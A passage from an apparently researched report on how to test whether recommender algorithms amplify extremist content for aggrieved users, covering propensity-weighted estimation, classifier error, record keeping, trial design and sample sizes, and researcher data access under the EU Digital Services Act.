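Suppose the platform deletes post A the next morning. If researchers can look up only posts that still exist, they will find one extremist post out of two instead of two out of three. The error is largest for the worst material, because platforms are most likely to remove it. A platform could avoid this error by keeping deleted posts in a secure archive, or by having reviewers classify posts under the study's definition before deleting them.

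### Why propensities matter

The candidate set is enough to work out what another ranking would have *shown* Tom in this request, but not how he would have *responded* to posts he never saw. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the standard remedy, called inverse propensity scoring, which gives more weight to responses that the system in use rarely had a chance to record:

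V = (1/n) Σ r × π_new(a|x) / π_log(a|x)

- *n* is the number of recommendations in the log, and Σ means adding up over all of them.
- *x* is the situation in which the system made a recommendation, including the user's history.
- *a* is the item it showed.
- *r* is the outcome of interest. Here it is 1 if the user opened an extremist post and 0 otherwise.
- π_log(a|x) is the logged propensity, the probability with which the system in use chose item *a* in situation *x*.
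- π_new(a|x) is the probability that the alternative ranking would have chosen it.
- *V* is the estimated average of *r* if the platform had used the alternative.

Suppose a platform demotes extremist posts, and researchers want to know what would happen if it stopped. The platform recommends one post to each of 1,000 users like Tom, choosing between an extremist post and a gardening post. It chooses the extremist post 20% of the time with the demotion, and would choose it 80% of the time without.

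| Post shown | Times shown | Extremist posts opened | π_log | π_new | Weight (π_new ÷ π_log) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist | 200 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 400 |
| Gardening | 800 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the log, 10% of users opened an extremist post. The estimated share without demotion is 400 ÷ 1,000, or 40%. This is correct, because 80% of users would see the extremist post and half of them would open it.

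The estimate becomes unstable when propensities are small. If the demotion led the platform to choose the extremist post only once in 1,000 times, each showing would get a weight of 800. If one user saw the post and opened it, the estimate would be 80%. If two did, it would be an impossible 160%, and if none did, it would be zero. The estimates would be right on average over many such logs, but researchers usually have only one log.

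Researchers sometimes estimate propensities afterwards from the log. This is risky because something missing from the log may have affected both what the system showed and how people responded. Jeunen and London (2023) show this risk with simulated data in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*.

Suppose a platform shows an extremist post to 90% of 500 users who have lingered on similar posts, and to 10% of 500 who haven't. Among those shown the post, 80% of the lingerers (360 people) and 10% of the others (5 people) open it. Researchers want to know how many would open the post if everyone saw it. With the correct propensities, the estimate is (360 ÷ 0.9 + 5 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 1,000 = 45%. Researchers without the data on lingering would see only that half of all users received the post. They would use a propensity of 0.5 for everyone and get (365 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 1,000 = 73%,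 and they couldn't detect the mistake from their log.

### When the system never shows the alternative

The method fails if the system could never have shown the alternative. Suppose the demotion kept the extremist post out of all 1,000 feeds. Nobody could open it, so every *r* is zero, and so is the estimate, although the true figure without demotion is 40%. Researchers would wrongly conclude that removing the demotion would be harmless.

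*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proved that the error equals the part of the alternative's average outcome that would have come from items the system never showed. Here the error is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the whole effect. Collecting a million more recommendations from the same system would not reduce the error.

This problem is common because large platforms often use rankings with no randomness, according to *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's example, a system can put three items in six orders but always uses the same one. A new ranking algorithm would use that order only 10% of the time, so the log contains no evidence about what people would do the other 90% of the time.

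Tanaka and colleagues propose using the probability that a user clicks an item instead of the probability that the system shows it. Even when a list's order never changes, people sometimes scroll down and click something near the bottom. If an item has a 20% chance of a click under the old ranking and a 48% chance under the new one, whatever people do after clicking it gets a weight of 2.4.

This method can't help with an extremist post that never entered the list, since nobody could click on it. It also assumes that what people do after clicking doesn't depend on the rest of the list. That seems doubtful here, because Tom may watch a video about crime by immigrants for longer if it appears among five similar ones.

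Researchers could instead use a model to predict how people would respond to items they never saw, or study only alternatives that the system sometimes showed. The predictions would be least reliable for items unlike any in the log, and limiting the alternatives might exclude the feed that researchers want as a baseline.

It would be better for the platform to choose a small share of its recommendations at random and record the probabilities. X's 2025 code has an option to add random noise to the ranking weights, but Bekavac and Mayer could not tell from the release whether X uses it. A small random share may also provide too little data on each post. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022), which argues that inverse propensity scoring isn't viable in production, gives the example of a log of a billion recommendations from a system that explores 1% of the time.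 Such a log would contain about ten million exploratory recommendations, or only one per post if they were spread evenly over ten million posts.

Propensities, the probabilities that the algorithm would make each recommendation, are of limited use for studying a feedback loop, even if they are recorded perfectly. A different first recommendation might have changed what a user clicked on and therefore every later recommendation, so researchers would have to weight whole sequences. If the alternative algorithm is four times as likely as the original to make each of ten recommendations, the weight for the sequence is 4¹⁰, or about a million, and that one user could outweigh everyone else in the study. Records of which feed the platform randomly assigned to each person are much more useful for studying changes over weeks.

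### Labelling extremist posts

Researchers can't do any of these calculations until they decide which posts are extremist. They would start by writing a definition with examples of difficult cases, such as a news report that quotes a violent speech. At least two people would then label a sample of posts without knowing which feed or user each came from, and discuss their disagreements. Most studies of browsing records labelled whole channels, but researchers can use the platform's impression records to label individual posts, so a white supremacist's video about cooking need not count as extremist.

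An AI classifier would have to label the remaining posts. Suppose that 0.2% of posts are extremist. The classifier has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it flags 95% of the extremist posts, and a specificity of 99%, meaning it correctly leaves 99% of the others alone. For 100,000 posts, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist posts | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Other posts | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |
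| Total | 1,188 | 98,812 | 100,000 |

Only 190 of the 1,188 flagged posts (16%) are extremist. Non-extremist posts are so much more common that the small share the classifier flags by mistake outnumbers the extremist posts it flags correctly.

Researchers who counted flagged posts would put the extremist share at 1.2%, about six times the true share. If 0.4% of posts under the recommender and 0.2% under the baseline were extremist, the classifier would flag 1.38% and 1.19%, because about 1% of the posts in each feed would be false alarms. Researchers would therefore underestimate amplification, measuring it as 1.16 instead of 2.

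In principle, researchers can correct for this with a formula:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.01188 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.002, or 0.2%, which is the true share. But the specificity must be known very accurately. If researchers believed it was 98.9% instead of 99%, they would get 0.09%, less than half the true share. At 98.8%, the result would be negative.

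Human review of a random sample is more reliable. If reviewers read 500 of the 1,188 flagged posts and find that 80 (16%) are extremist, researchers can estimate that about 190 of all the flagged posts are extremist, with a margin of error of about 40 either way.

Researchers also need to check the posts the classifier didn't flag, which is harder because so few of these are extremist. Even if reviewers read 3,000 of them and found nothing, the true rate could be as high as 0.1%. That would be 99 missed posts, about half as many as the classifier caught. Reviewers can work more efficiently by reading a larger share of the posts the classifier nearly flagged. Researchers then divide each result by that post's chance of being picked for review, which is the same idea as inverse propensity scoring.

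The review should cover aggrieved users and other users separately, and each feed separately. Tom's feed is full of angry but lawful posts about immigration, which a classifier may wrongly flag as extremist. Suppose 0.2% of posts are extremist in both Tom's feed and Ana's, but the classifier wrongly flags 3% of the other posts in his feed and 1% in hers. It would flag 3.2% of his posts and 1.2% of hers, and researchers who trusted it would conclude that Tom sees nearly three times as much extremist content as Ana.

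A platform's own labels can't replace this work unless the platform publishes their definitions. X's 2025 code uses labels such as "spam" and "low quality" from Grok, X's language model, but Bekavac and Mayer found no definitions of them in the release. They also note that a label's name can mislead. Files from Muse, an AI agent made by Meta, describe a list of blocked websites as a "safety blocklist", but the list includes the BBC and the *New York Times*.

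### What public sources leave out

Published source code can leave out much of the system. Bekavac and Mayer traced X's 2025 code back from the finished feed and found 13 places where the code depended on something missing from the release. The missing parts included the ranking models, the instructions given to Grok and the values of 30 ranking weights.

X has since filled some of these gaps. Its January 2026 release still lacked the trained model and the data behind it, as researchers complained in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). In August, X published the weights, and its head of product, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch that outsiders could run the ranker, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. But researchers would also need Tom's history and the posts available then to reproduce his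 feed on a particular evening.

Published code can also contain parts that no longer run, and Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 settings that appear only in those parts. In 2023, Twitter's code multiplied the scores of posts from accounts with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for other people. The 2025 code no longer did this, but it still gave the ranking model each account's checkmark status. Nobody outside X can tell from the 2025 code how much an extremist account gains by paying for a checkmark.

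The 2025 code suggests that useful records would be easy to make. For each feed request, it could log the user's ID and how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts the user received. This logging is off by default, and the release doesn't show whether X turned it on. A platform that can count political posts for each viewer could count extremist ones in the same way, although such a log would be sensitive.

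In August, X also introduced a tool that lets people who have posted at least ten times in a month download statistics about their account. The file shows whether X has applied labels to the account or its posts, which is useful to people who suspect that X is limiting their reach, but it doesn't cover what X showed them.

Some platforms offer researchers an interface for collecting public posts, which can supply the text of an extremist post and perhaps its number of views, but not who the viewers were or how they found the post. Fifty thousand views could mean that the recommender showed the post to 50,000 strangers, or that its author's followers kept returning to it. Seiling and colleagues report that the public data researchers received under the EU's rules had quality problems in the first year.

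Platforms' transparency reports usually give totals or averages, which can hide heavy exposure among a few people. Suppose 10,000 users each see 100 posts a day, and 500 of these million impressions are extremist. The reported share would be 0.05%. But if 100 people received 400 of the 500, extremist posts would make up 4% of what they see, compared with 0.01% for everyone else. Even a report with that breakdown wouldn't show whether the 100 people had grievances.

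### How long to keep the records

If a platform keeps impressions, its records of what each user was shown, for only 90 days, researchers can't find out whether recommendations led a user to an extremist account two years ago. Some records of exposure exist for other purposes, such as avoiding repeats. X's code from May 2026 looks up what each user has already been shown, according to Machine Learning At Scale, a newsletter. One of these records is a Bloom filter, a compact structure that shows whether a user has probably seen a post, but not when or in what position. Such records may also cover only a short period. X's 2025 code dropped posts more than 48 hours old, so avoiding repeats would require only two days of history.

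Regulators can order a platform to keep more data. The EU has ordered X to preserve data about its algorithm through 2026, according to Tech Labari's *What You Need To Know About X's New Algorithm*. That data would be of little use for testing the claim unless it included what individual users saw.

Privacy is a good reason not to keep every record. The *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, advises researchers to request the least identifiable data possible and keep them for the shortest time necessary. Storage is also a problem, because one user making ten requests a day, with 1,700 candidates per request, would generate about 6.2 million candidate records a year.

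A platform could deal with both problems by keeping every impression for a random sample of accounts from the day they join, and saving full candidate sets for only one request in 1,000. It has to sample accounts as well as requests, because scattered requests from many people can't show how one person's feed changed. It would also need to archive the models, since a version number is useless if the model it refers to has been deleted.

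### Linking survey answers to the records

Researchers could link people's survey answers to their platform records without telling the platform who is aggrieved:

1. A survey company asks people about their grievances before the period under study. It also asks for their account names and their permission to link the two.
2. It gives each person a random code, and sends the platform the account names and codes but no answers.
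3. The platform replaces each account name in its records with the code and puts the records in a secure system.
4. The survey company sends the answers to the same system, also under the codes, and researchers analyse the combined data there.
5. The survey company destroys the list that connects names to codes once nobody needs it for follow-up surveys.

Even with names removed, anyone who searched for the public replies in Tom's records could probably find his account. Coimisiún na Meán reminds researchers that data with codes instead of names still count as personal data under EU privacy law.

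Truly anonymous records would be safer, but researchers could not attach survey answers to them afterwards. For a study of grievance, somebody would have to link the answers before making the records anonymous. When Coimisiún na Meán surveyed 116 researchers between March and May 2025, 57% expected to request anonymous records of individuals, the highest share for any type of data.

The platform would know which accounts were in the study and could treat them differently. To make this harder, the survey company could mix the participants' accounts with thousands of others and discard the extra records later. But it would then be handling the records of people who had not agreed to take part, which might be unlawful. An independent auditor could instead check a few participants' feeds against the platform's records, which would be less intrusive.

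Aggrieved people may also be less willing to take part. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people surveyed are aggrieved, and 30% of them agree to link their records, compared with 60% of the others. The study would have 30 aggrieved users and 540 others. Giving the 30 more weight would restore their group's share of the sample, but it wouldn't make up for missing the angriest people if they had refused. Everyone answered the survey, so researchers can at least check whether the aggrieved people who refused reported stronger grievances than those who agreed.

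Finally, people may have more than one account. If Tom uses one for football and another for politics and mentions only the first, the study will record him as an aggrieved user who sees no extremist content. The survey can ask about other accounts, but people may not disclose accounts they hide from their families.

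## Which study designs would give an answer, and how many users would they need?

A randomised trial could test most of the claim if researchers surveyed people first, changed their feeds at random and then followed them for months. Researchers could get partial answers sooner from existing records, but they would have to make assumptions that a trial would not need.

### A trial that starts with the survey

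1. The researchers publish their definitions of grievance, extremist content, heavy consumption and the baseline feed, along with the analysis they plan, before they collect any data.
2. A survey company asks existing users about their grievances. It puts the same questions to people opening a new account, before they see their first feed.
3. For two weeks, existing users keep their normal feed while the platform records what they see and do. Stray and colleagues recorded behaviour for at least 14 days before they changed anything.
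4. The platform assigns people at random to the normal recommender or the baseline. It does this separately for aggrieved and other users, and for new and existing ones.
5. For at least six months, the platform logs what each person sees and watches. The survey company asks about beliefs again after three months, six months and a year.
6. The researchers compare the groups as the platform assigned them, and they include people who switched feeds or quit.

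The trial needs new users because existing users may already follow accounts that the recommender suggested. This could explain why Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect when they turned the recommender off. If the trial finds an effect only in new users, earlier recommendations may already have affected existing users.

New users follow nobody, so their chronological feed would be empty. The platform could ask all of them to choose accounts from the same long list when they join. It should also turn off account suggestions for the baseline group, or the recommender would still influence what that group sees.

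The trial has to last for months because users take about three months to adapt to a change in ranking, according to industry experience cited by Stray and colleagues.

Adding two groups of users would test the feedback loop. For the first group, the recommender would stop learning from users' behaviour after the first month. The second group would get the normal recommender, except that it would demote extremist posts.

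| Link | Result that would support it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detectable behaviour | A model can pick out aggrieved users from the two weeks of records, even among people who never looked for extremist content | The model does no better than chance |
| 2. Amplification | Aggrieved users see a larger extremist share on the recommender than on the baseline | The share is equal or smaller |
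| 3. Greater amplification for aggrieved users | Amplification is higher for aggrieved users than for others | It is equal or lower |
| 4. Feedback loop | Exposure climbs faster when the recommender keeps learning, and demotion makes people search for less extremist content | Either difference is missing |
| 5. Beliefs or conduct | Aggrieved users approve of violence more under the normal recommender than under the one that demotes extremist posts | The two groups answer alike, and the trial is large enough to rule out an effect that matters |

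For the last link, the group with demotion is a better comparison than the baseline group, because a chronological feed also changes how much news people see and how long they stay. Those changes, rather than extremist posts, could explain a difference in beliefs.

### How many people?

Suppose that 1% of aggrieved users become heavy consumers of extremist content on the baseline feed and 1.5% do on the recommender. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is real (the power). The number of people they need in each group is:

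n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power, while p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. These values give 7.84 × 0.024675 ÷ 0.000025, or about 7,700 aggrieved users per group. If the recommender raised the rate only to 1.25%, the trial would need about 28,000 per group. If a trial with 7,700 per group found no difference, researchers could rule out a rise of more than about 0.3 percentage points.

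Other outcomes need very different numbers of users. The rates in this table are invented, and the first row assumes that exposure has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between people.

| Outcome among aggrieved users | Baseline | Recommender | Aggrieved users per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average extremist share of impressions | 2% | 4% | 250 |
| Approval of violence | – | 0.1 standard deviations higher | 1,600 |
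| Heavy extremist consumption | 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| Violent acts | 0.03% | 0.045% | 260,000 |

A study of a few hundred aggrieved users could show whether the recommender amplifies extremist content for them, but no realistic trial could show whether it makes them violent.

Researchers don't know who is aggrieved until they ask. If 5% of users are aggrieved, an unscreened study needs about 155,000 people per group, or 310,000 in all, to include 7,700 aggrieved users in each group. Researchers could instead ask all 310,000 a few screening questions and follow only the 15,500 who are aggrieved. If the questions cost $2 per person and six months of follow-up cost $50 per person, screening would cut the total cost from about $16 million to $1.4 million. Following an equal number of other users for comparison would add about $0.8 million.

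The platform could reduce the number of surveys by first using a model to pick out users whose behavior suggests they are aggrieved. If the model correctly classifies 80% of aggrieved users and 80% of the rest, researchers would need to survey about 89,000 people instead of 310,000. But they would miss aggrieved users who behave like everybody else. The recommender probably can't detect those people either, so leaving them out could make its average effect on aggrieved users look too large.

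Showing that the recommender affects aggrieved users *more* than others can take far more people, because researchers must compare two rises, each with its own margin of error. Suppose heavy consumption among other users also starts at 1% and rises to 1.25%. The two rises differ by only 0.25 percentage points, and detecting that difference takes about 59,000 aggrieved users and 59,000 others per group. If the rate among other users instead stayed at 0.1% on both feeds, about 8,400 of each per group would be enough.

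Comparing ratios is even harder when an outcome is rare. If heavy consumption rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among other users, their ratio would be 1.2, compared with 1.5 for aggrieved users. An unscreened study would need about 820,000 people per group to tell these ratios apart. Researchers would do better to test the third link by measuring exposure, since every participant sees thousands of posts.

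Some participants also drop out. Of the 17,095 people who installed Stray and colleagues' browser extension, 3,739 (22%) completed the final survey. At that rate, a trial would have to start with about 35,000 aggrieved users per group to finish with 7,700, and researchers would have to screen 1.4 million people to find them. Gauthier and colleagues paid members of a survey panel and kept 82% of them for seven weeks. If the platform ran the trial, it could keep measuring consumption even when people ignored the surveys.

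Some participants won't stay on their assigned feed. Among those whose settings Gauthier and colleagues could check, 89% complied. If 10% of each group used the other group's feed, the measured rise would shrink from 0.5 points to 0.4, and the trial would need about 12,100 aggrieved users per group.

### Reanalysing tests that platforms have already run

Platforms constantly run A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a feature. Vetted researchers can request the results under the European Commission's rules. Some tests will have changed how much extremist content people saw, for instance by giving replies more weight in the ranking.

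Researchers would need records of individual users, since a platform's summary of a test probably gives only averages. They would also need a measure of each user's grievance from before the test. A few users may happen to have answered a suitable survey, but for most, researchers would have to infer grievance from earlier behaviour, which is ambiguous.

This design assumes that the platform assigned people at random and kept the records of everyone it assigned. Researchers can partly check this by comparing the groups' behaviour before the test. They should also request every ranking test from a given period, because a platform that chose which tests to share could leave out embarrassing ones. Many tests may have been too short to reveal a slow change in beliefs.

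### Natural experiments

When a platform changes its algorithm for everyone, researchers can compare what happens next with a projection of the earlier trend. They must assume that the trend would have continued without the change.

For example, YouTube decided in January 2019 to recommend less borderline content. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) tracked how often people shared certain YouTube videos on Twitter and Reddit during the eight months around the announcement. Sharing of conspiracy videos and of videos from a network of politically extreme channels began to decline on both sites, while sharing of mainstream news videos grew. But on Reddit, people shared more videos from channels that specialise in conspiracy theories, perhaps because YouTube had replaced the worst videos in its recommendations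 with milder ones from the same channels.

Buntain and colleagues acknowledge that they had to guess a lot, because YouTube didn't disclose which videos it had stopped recommending and introduced the change gradually. Other researchers' data show a sharp fall in recommendations of the extreme network's videos in mid-February, but recommendations of conspiracy videos did not reach their low point until spring. In June, YouTube also announced that it would remove white supremacist videos. The mainstream news videos were meant to be an unaffected comparison, but YouTube may have recommended them more often in place of the videos it demoted. The study also counted shares rather than views, so people could have watched as many conspiracy videos as before.

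YouTube's own records could settle most of this. They should show when it demoted each video and who saw it before and after. Most participants in the study by Chen and colleagues had answered its questions about resentment just before the change. If YouTube still has those participants' records from 2019, and the participants agree to share them, researchers could test whether the change affected resentful viewers differently, though the sample is small.

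A change that reaches some countries months before others makes a better natural experiment than one that reaches every country at once, because an event that affects every country, such as a war, should affect both groups. Researchers then need to assume only that the two groups' trends would have stayed parallel without the change.

Researchers should report counts as well as shares. Zaman and colleagues found that Facebook's 2018 "Meaningful Social Interactions" update, which ranked posts from public pages lower, greatly increased the political share of what people could see from the pages and groups they followed. The share rose because non-political posts lost visibility, not because there were more political ones.

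### Just above and just below the cut-off

X's software picks the 50 highest-ranked posts for a feed, leaving out the 51st even if its score is almost identical to the 50th's. Researchers could use a regression discontinuity design to compare people for whom an extremist post ranked just inside the top 50 with people for whom it ranked just outside.

Suppose an extremist post just made the cut for 50,000 people and just missed it for another 50,000. Over the next week, 3% of the first group opened another extremist post, compared with 2.6% of the second. Making the cut therefore raised the figure by 0.4 percentage points. If only 20% of people scrolled far enough to see the 50th post, the effect on those who saw it was 0.4 ÷ 0.2, or 2 percentage points. This last step also assumes that the post has no effect on people who never reach it.

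The design assumes that people just above and just below the cut-off are alike. According to *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019), a standard guide, it works if those affected can't sort themselves precisely around the threshold. That condition seems plausible for X's 50th place, because no creator can control a post's exact rank in a particular stranger's feed.

It is less plausible that posts just above and just below a moderation threshold are alike. Suppose a platform demotes every post that its software rates above 0.8 for extremism. Experienced extremists may have learned which code words keep a post at 0.79 instead of 0.81. The posts just below the threshold would then come from more skilful authors, who might have won more followers anyway.

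Even if the assumption holds, the result applies only to posts near the cut-off. The effect of one extra post at the bottom of a feed is weak evidence of what months of extremist posts at the top would do.

### Working backwards from heavy consumers

Heavy consumers of extremist content are rare, so most people in a trial never become one. In a case-control study, researchers start with people who became heavy consumers (the cases) and compare their earlier records with those of similar people who didn't (the controls).

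Suppose 60% of the cases had received recommendations for extremist channels before they first watched one, compared with 50% of the controls. The odds are 1.5 for the cases (60 ÷ 40) and 1 for the controls (50 ÷ 50), so the odds ratio is 1.5. When an outcome is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, so this result corresponds to the rise from 1% to 1.5% in the trial. Researchers could detect it with about 385 cases and 385 controls, instead of the 15,500 people needed for the trial. A case-control study may be the only practical design for studying violent acts.

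The main assumption of a case-control study is that nothing else explains both the recommendations and the later viewing. This is hard to believe here because recommenders are designed to find people who will watch. The system may have recommended extremist channels to a user because it correctly predicted that he would become a heavy consumer anyway. Researchers could match cases with controls to whom the system had given similar scores. Better still, they could look for cases among people in an old A/B test and count how many came from each version, because the test assigned versions at random.

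The controls must also come from the same population as the cases, and researchers must choose them without regard to what the platform recommended. Missing records can prevent this. If the platform has deleted the accounts of the most extreme users, only the milder cases will remain.

### One person's feed can change another's

The sample sizes above assume that each person's feed affects only that person. But if Tom gets the recommender feed and shares an extremist post, his friend on the baseline feed may see it. If such sharing raised heavy consumption in the baseline group from 1% to 1.1%, the measured effect would be a fifth too small, and the trial would need about 12,600 aggrieved users per group instead of 7,700.

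Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning everyone in a town or circle of friends to the same feed. But people in such a cluster tend to resemble each other, so each person adds less information. With 100 aggrieved users per cluster and a correlation of only 0.01 between them, the required number would double to about 15,400 per group.

Users in the two groups can also affect each other without ever meeting, because if both groups' recommenders learn from the same data, what one group clicks changes what the other sees. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. They found signs of it in a test on a large commercial recommender. The test promoted recent posts in some countries but not in others. Among the untreated countries, engagement with recent posts was higher where users had previously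 watched much the same content as users in the treated countries.

Each recommender could instead learn only from its own group's data. Brennan and colleagues warn that both would then have less data, which may harm one more than the other, especially if the groups differ in size. In the proposed trial, a recommender trained on a small group might be worse than the platform's normal one at finding extremist posts for Tom.

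### Creators

The trial would not show whether creators produce more hostile posts because the recommender rewards those posts. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) makes the general point that a test that assigns only users can't measure effects on creators, because both groups share the same creators. Moving 1% of users to another feed would also barely change what creators earn from hostile posts.

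One solution is to split the creators as well, so that each group of users sees only its own group of creators, but the smaller pool of creators also changes the feeds. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, by isolating groups without changing the algorithm. When the share of creators available to a group was cut from 70% to 10%, viewing time for new content from unfamiliar accounts fell by 12.3%. The effect on the whole feed was at most about a tenth as large.

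Extremist content may be especially sensitive to such a split because there is so little of it. If only 20 extremist accounts on a platform would appeal to Tom, a group with a random 10% of creators would include two of them on average, with a 12% chance of including none.

Shen and colleagues show mathematically that a bigger platform doesn't always solve this problem. If a few items suit a viewer far better than the rest, the proportion of engagement lost depends on the share of creators removed, not on the original number of creators.

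A platform could instead change the ranking for entire countries or languages, which would give creators there a reason to adapt. But a trial with 20 countries has only 20 units to compare, however many people live in them, and one terrorist attack could distort the result.

### Is it ethical to raise exposure?

The proposed trial wouldn't give anyone a more dangerous recommender than the platform's current one, and the group on the normal feed would see no change. Some people in the baseline group could see more extremist content than before, because a chronological feed favours accounts that post constantly. The researchers could exclude anyone who already follows extremist accounts, but they would then learn less about the people of most interest.

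Adding extremist posts to aggrieved people's feeds would be much harder to justify than showing them fewer. If the claim is true, the added posts could harm the participants and lead some of them to attack or harass people who never agreed to take part. Showing participants fewer extremist posts adds no such danger, and they lose little by missing some.

A study that only reduces exposure to extremist posts can't show what would happen if exposure increased. Among existing users, it also can't show the effect of posts they saw before it began. Studying new users avoids the second problem, although they may have seen extremist material elsewhere. If the platform demotes extremist posts for half of the new users from their first day, comparing the two halves will show the effect of normal rather than reduced exposure.

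Consent is also difficult. Condom-Tibau and colleagues note that it is harder to inform people, let them opt out and explain the study afterwards in larger studies. In its "emotional contagion" experiment, which remains controversial, Facebook changed how many cheerful or gloomy posts people saw and relied on its general terms of use instead of asking for their consent.

Participants may behave differently if researchers tell them the study is about extremism. Researchers could instead say that the study changes the feed and records political content, then explain the full purpose at the end. An independent board should check the results during the trial and be able to stop it if approval of violence rises in one group. The researchers also need to decide in advance what they will do if a participant threatens somebody.

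### What researchers can do without the platform

A browser extension can change a feed after the platform has sent it. Stray and colleagues built one that intercepted the first 50 to 100 posts or comments and sent their text to a server, which could reorder them, remove some or add others. Everyone's feed came back after half a second, including the control group's, so loading times didn't differ between the groups.

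Researchers could use such an extension to hide extremist posts from half of a group of aggrieved users. The extension receives the platform's original feed before changing it, so they could also test part of the feedback loop. If the platform gradually sends fewer extremist posts to users who no longer see them, then those users' behavior must affect what it recommends.

The extension can't change feeds in phone apps. If 40% of Tom's use is on a computer and the extension halves the extremist posts he sees there, his total exposure falls by only 20%. It also can't change how the platform's software learns or what creators earn.

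Researchers can show everyone the same posts by inserting their own. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes how to do this inside Reddit's interface, and 219 people helped test whether the changes looked genuine. Bluesky, an open social network, lets outsiders build recommenders, so researchers could control the ranking there, but their results would apply to their own recommender on Bluesky, not to TikTok's or X's.

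A browser study that screened people first might recruit 2,000 aggrieved users and split them into two groups. That would be plenty to measure exposure, and enough to detect an average change in beliefs of about 0.13 standard deviations. But the study could reliably detect an increase in heavy consumption only if it rose from 1% to at least about 2.7%.

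## Who can obtain these records, and on what terms?

The platforms hold almost all of these records. Outside researchers used to see them only when a platform chose to share them or an employee leaked them. The EU's Digital Services Act now gives researchers a legal right to request them, but as of 16 September 2026 regulators had not approved any requests for non-public data. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, reported this in a keynote that day, which Bruns (2026) summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

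### Two routes under Article 40

The Act places its heaviest duties on services that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about 10% of the population. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube qualify. The European Commission added Reddit in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026), and Reddit has until the end of December to comply (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). Gab is far too small for Article 40 to apply, regardless of how many extremists use it.

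Paragraph 12 of Article 40 covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts. Academics and researchers at non-profit organisations can apply directly to the platform, which must give them access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. Researchers can use this route to get the text of an extremist post, but not the list of people who saw it.

Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, including the history of what each user was shown, so it is the most important route for testing the claim. Applicants must persuade a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, to approve them as vetted researchers. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision. For most large platforms that country is Ireland, whose regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 15 of the 25 services covered in 2025. On its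 guidance page, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the regulator tells researchers to consider first whether public data would be enough.

Vetted researchers may use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU or the measures platforms take against them. According to Peers, these risks include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on elections, civic discourse and public security. A study of aggrieved users and extremist content should qualify, since some of that content is illegal and the rest may affect public security. Researchers outside the EU may also apply, as Seiling and colleagues point out, but the risk they study must be in the EU. A team in Chicago could ask for the records of TikTok users in Germany but couldn't use Article 40 to study radicalisation in Ohio.

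Neither paragraph of Article 40 obliges a platform to run an experiment, but researchers may be able to run one themselves, because the Act also requires large platforms to offer at least one recommender that isn't based on profiling. Researchers could survey people in the EU about their grievances, ask a randomly chosen half to switch to that option, and then request all participants' impressions under paragraph 4. This would resemble the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, with a measure of grievance and the platform's own logs added. The researchers would have to use the platform's non-profiled feed as their baseline, though. TikTok's shows generally popular videos, and comparing against those would make amplification look larger than comparing against a feed of followed accounts would.

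### An application, step by step

A team at a German university might survey 2,000 TikTok users about their grievances and get their consent to link their answers to TikTok's records. To obtain six months of impressions, the team would follow the procedure in the European Commission's delegated regulation of July 2025, which fills in the details of paragraph 4.

1. *The team finds out what TikTok holds.* TikTok must publish a catalogue of its data and suggest how researchers could use each kind securely. The catalogue needn't be complete, and the team can ask for things that aren't in it.
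2. *The team applies through the Commission's online portal.* It must prove that its members work for a research organisation and are independent of commercial interests. It must also disclose its funding, explain why it needs each kind of data and for which period, describe its security measures and promise to publish the results free of charge.
3. *The Irish regulator decides.* It has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, and can take longer if it gives reasons.
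4. *The regulator sends TikTok a "reasoned request".* This sets the dates on which access begins and ends. It also says whether the team will receive the data or must analyse them inside a secure system.
5. *TikTok may seek changes within 15 days.* It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would create a significant risk to the security of its service or to confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative, and the regulator has 15 days to decide.
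6. *TikTok may ask for mediation if it disagrees.* It has five working days to ask, and it pays the costs. The regulator can refuse to take part. If mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands.
7. *TikTok provides the data.* It must include whatever the team needs to understand them, such as codebooks and logs of changes.

The regulation allows up to 20 working days to start mediation and another 40 to finish it. If every stage takes its full time, the team will wait almost eight months. If TikTok kept impressions for only 90 days, the records that existed when the team applied would be gone by then. The team should apply before the period it wants to study, or ask for the data to accumulate in a secure archive.

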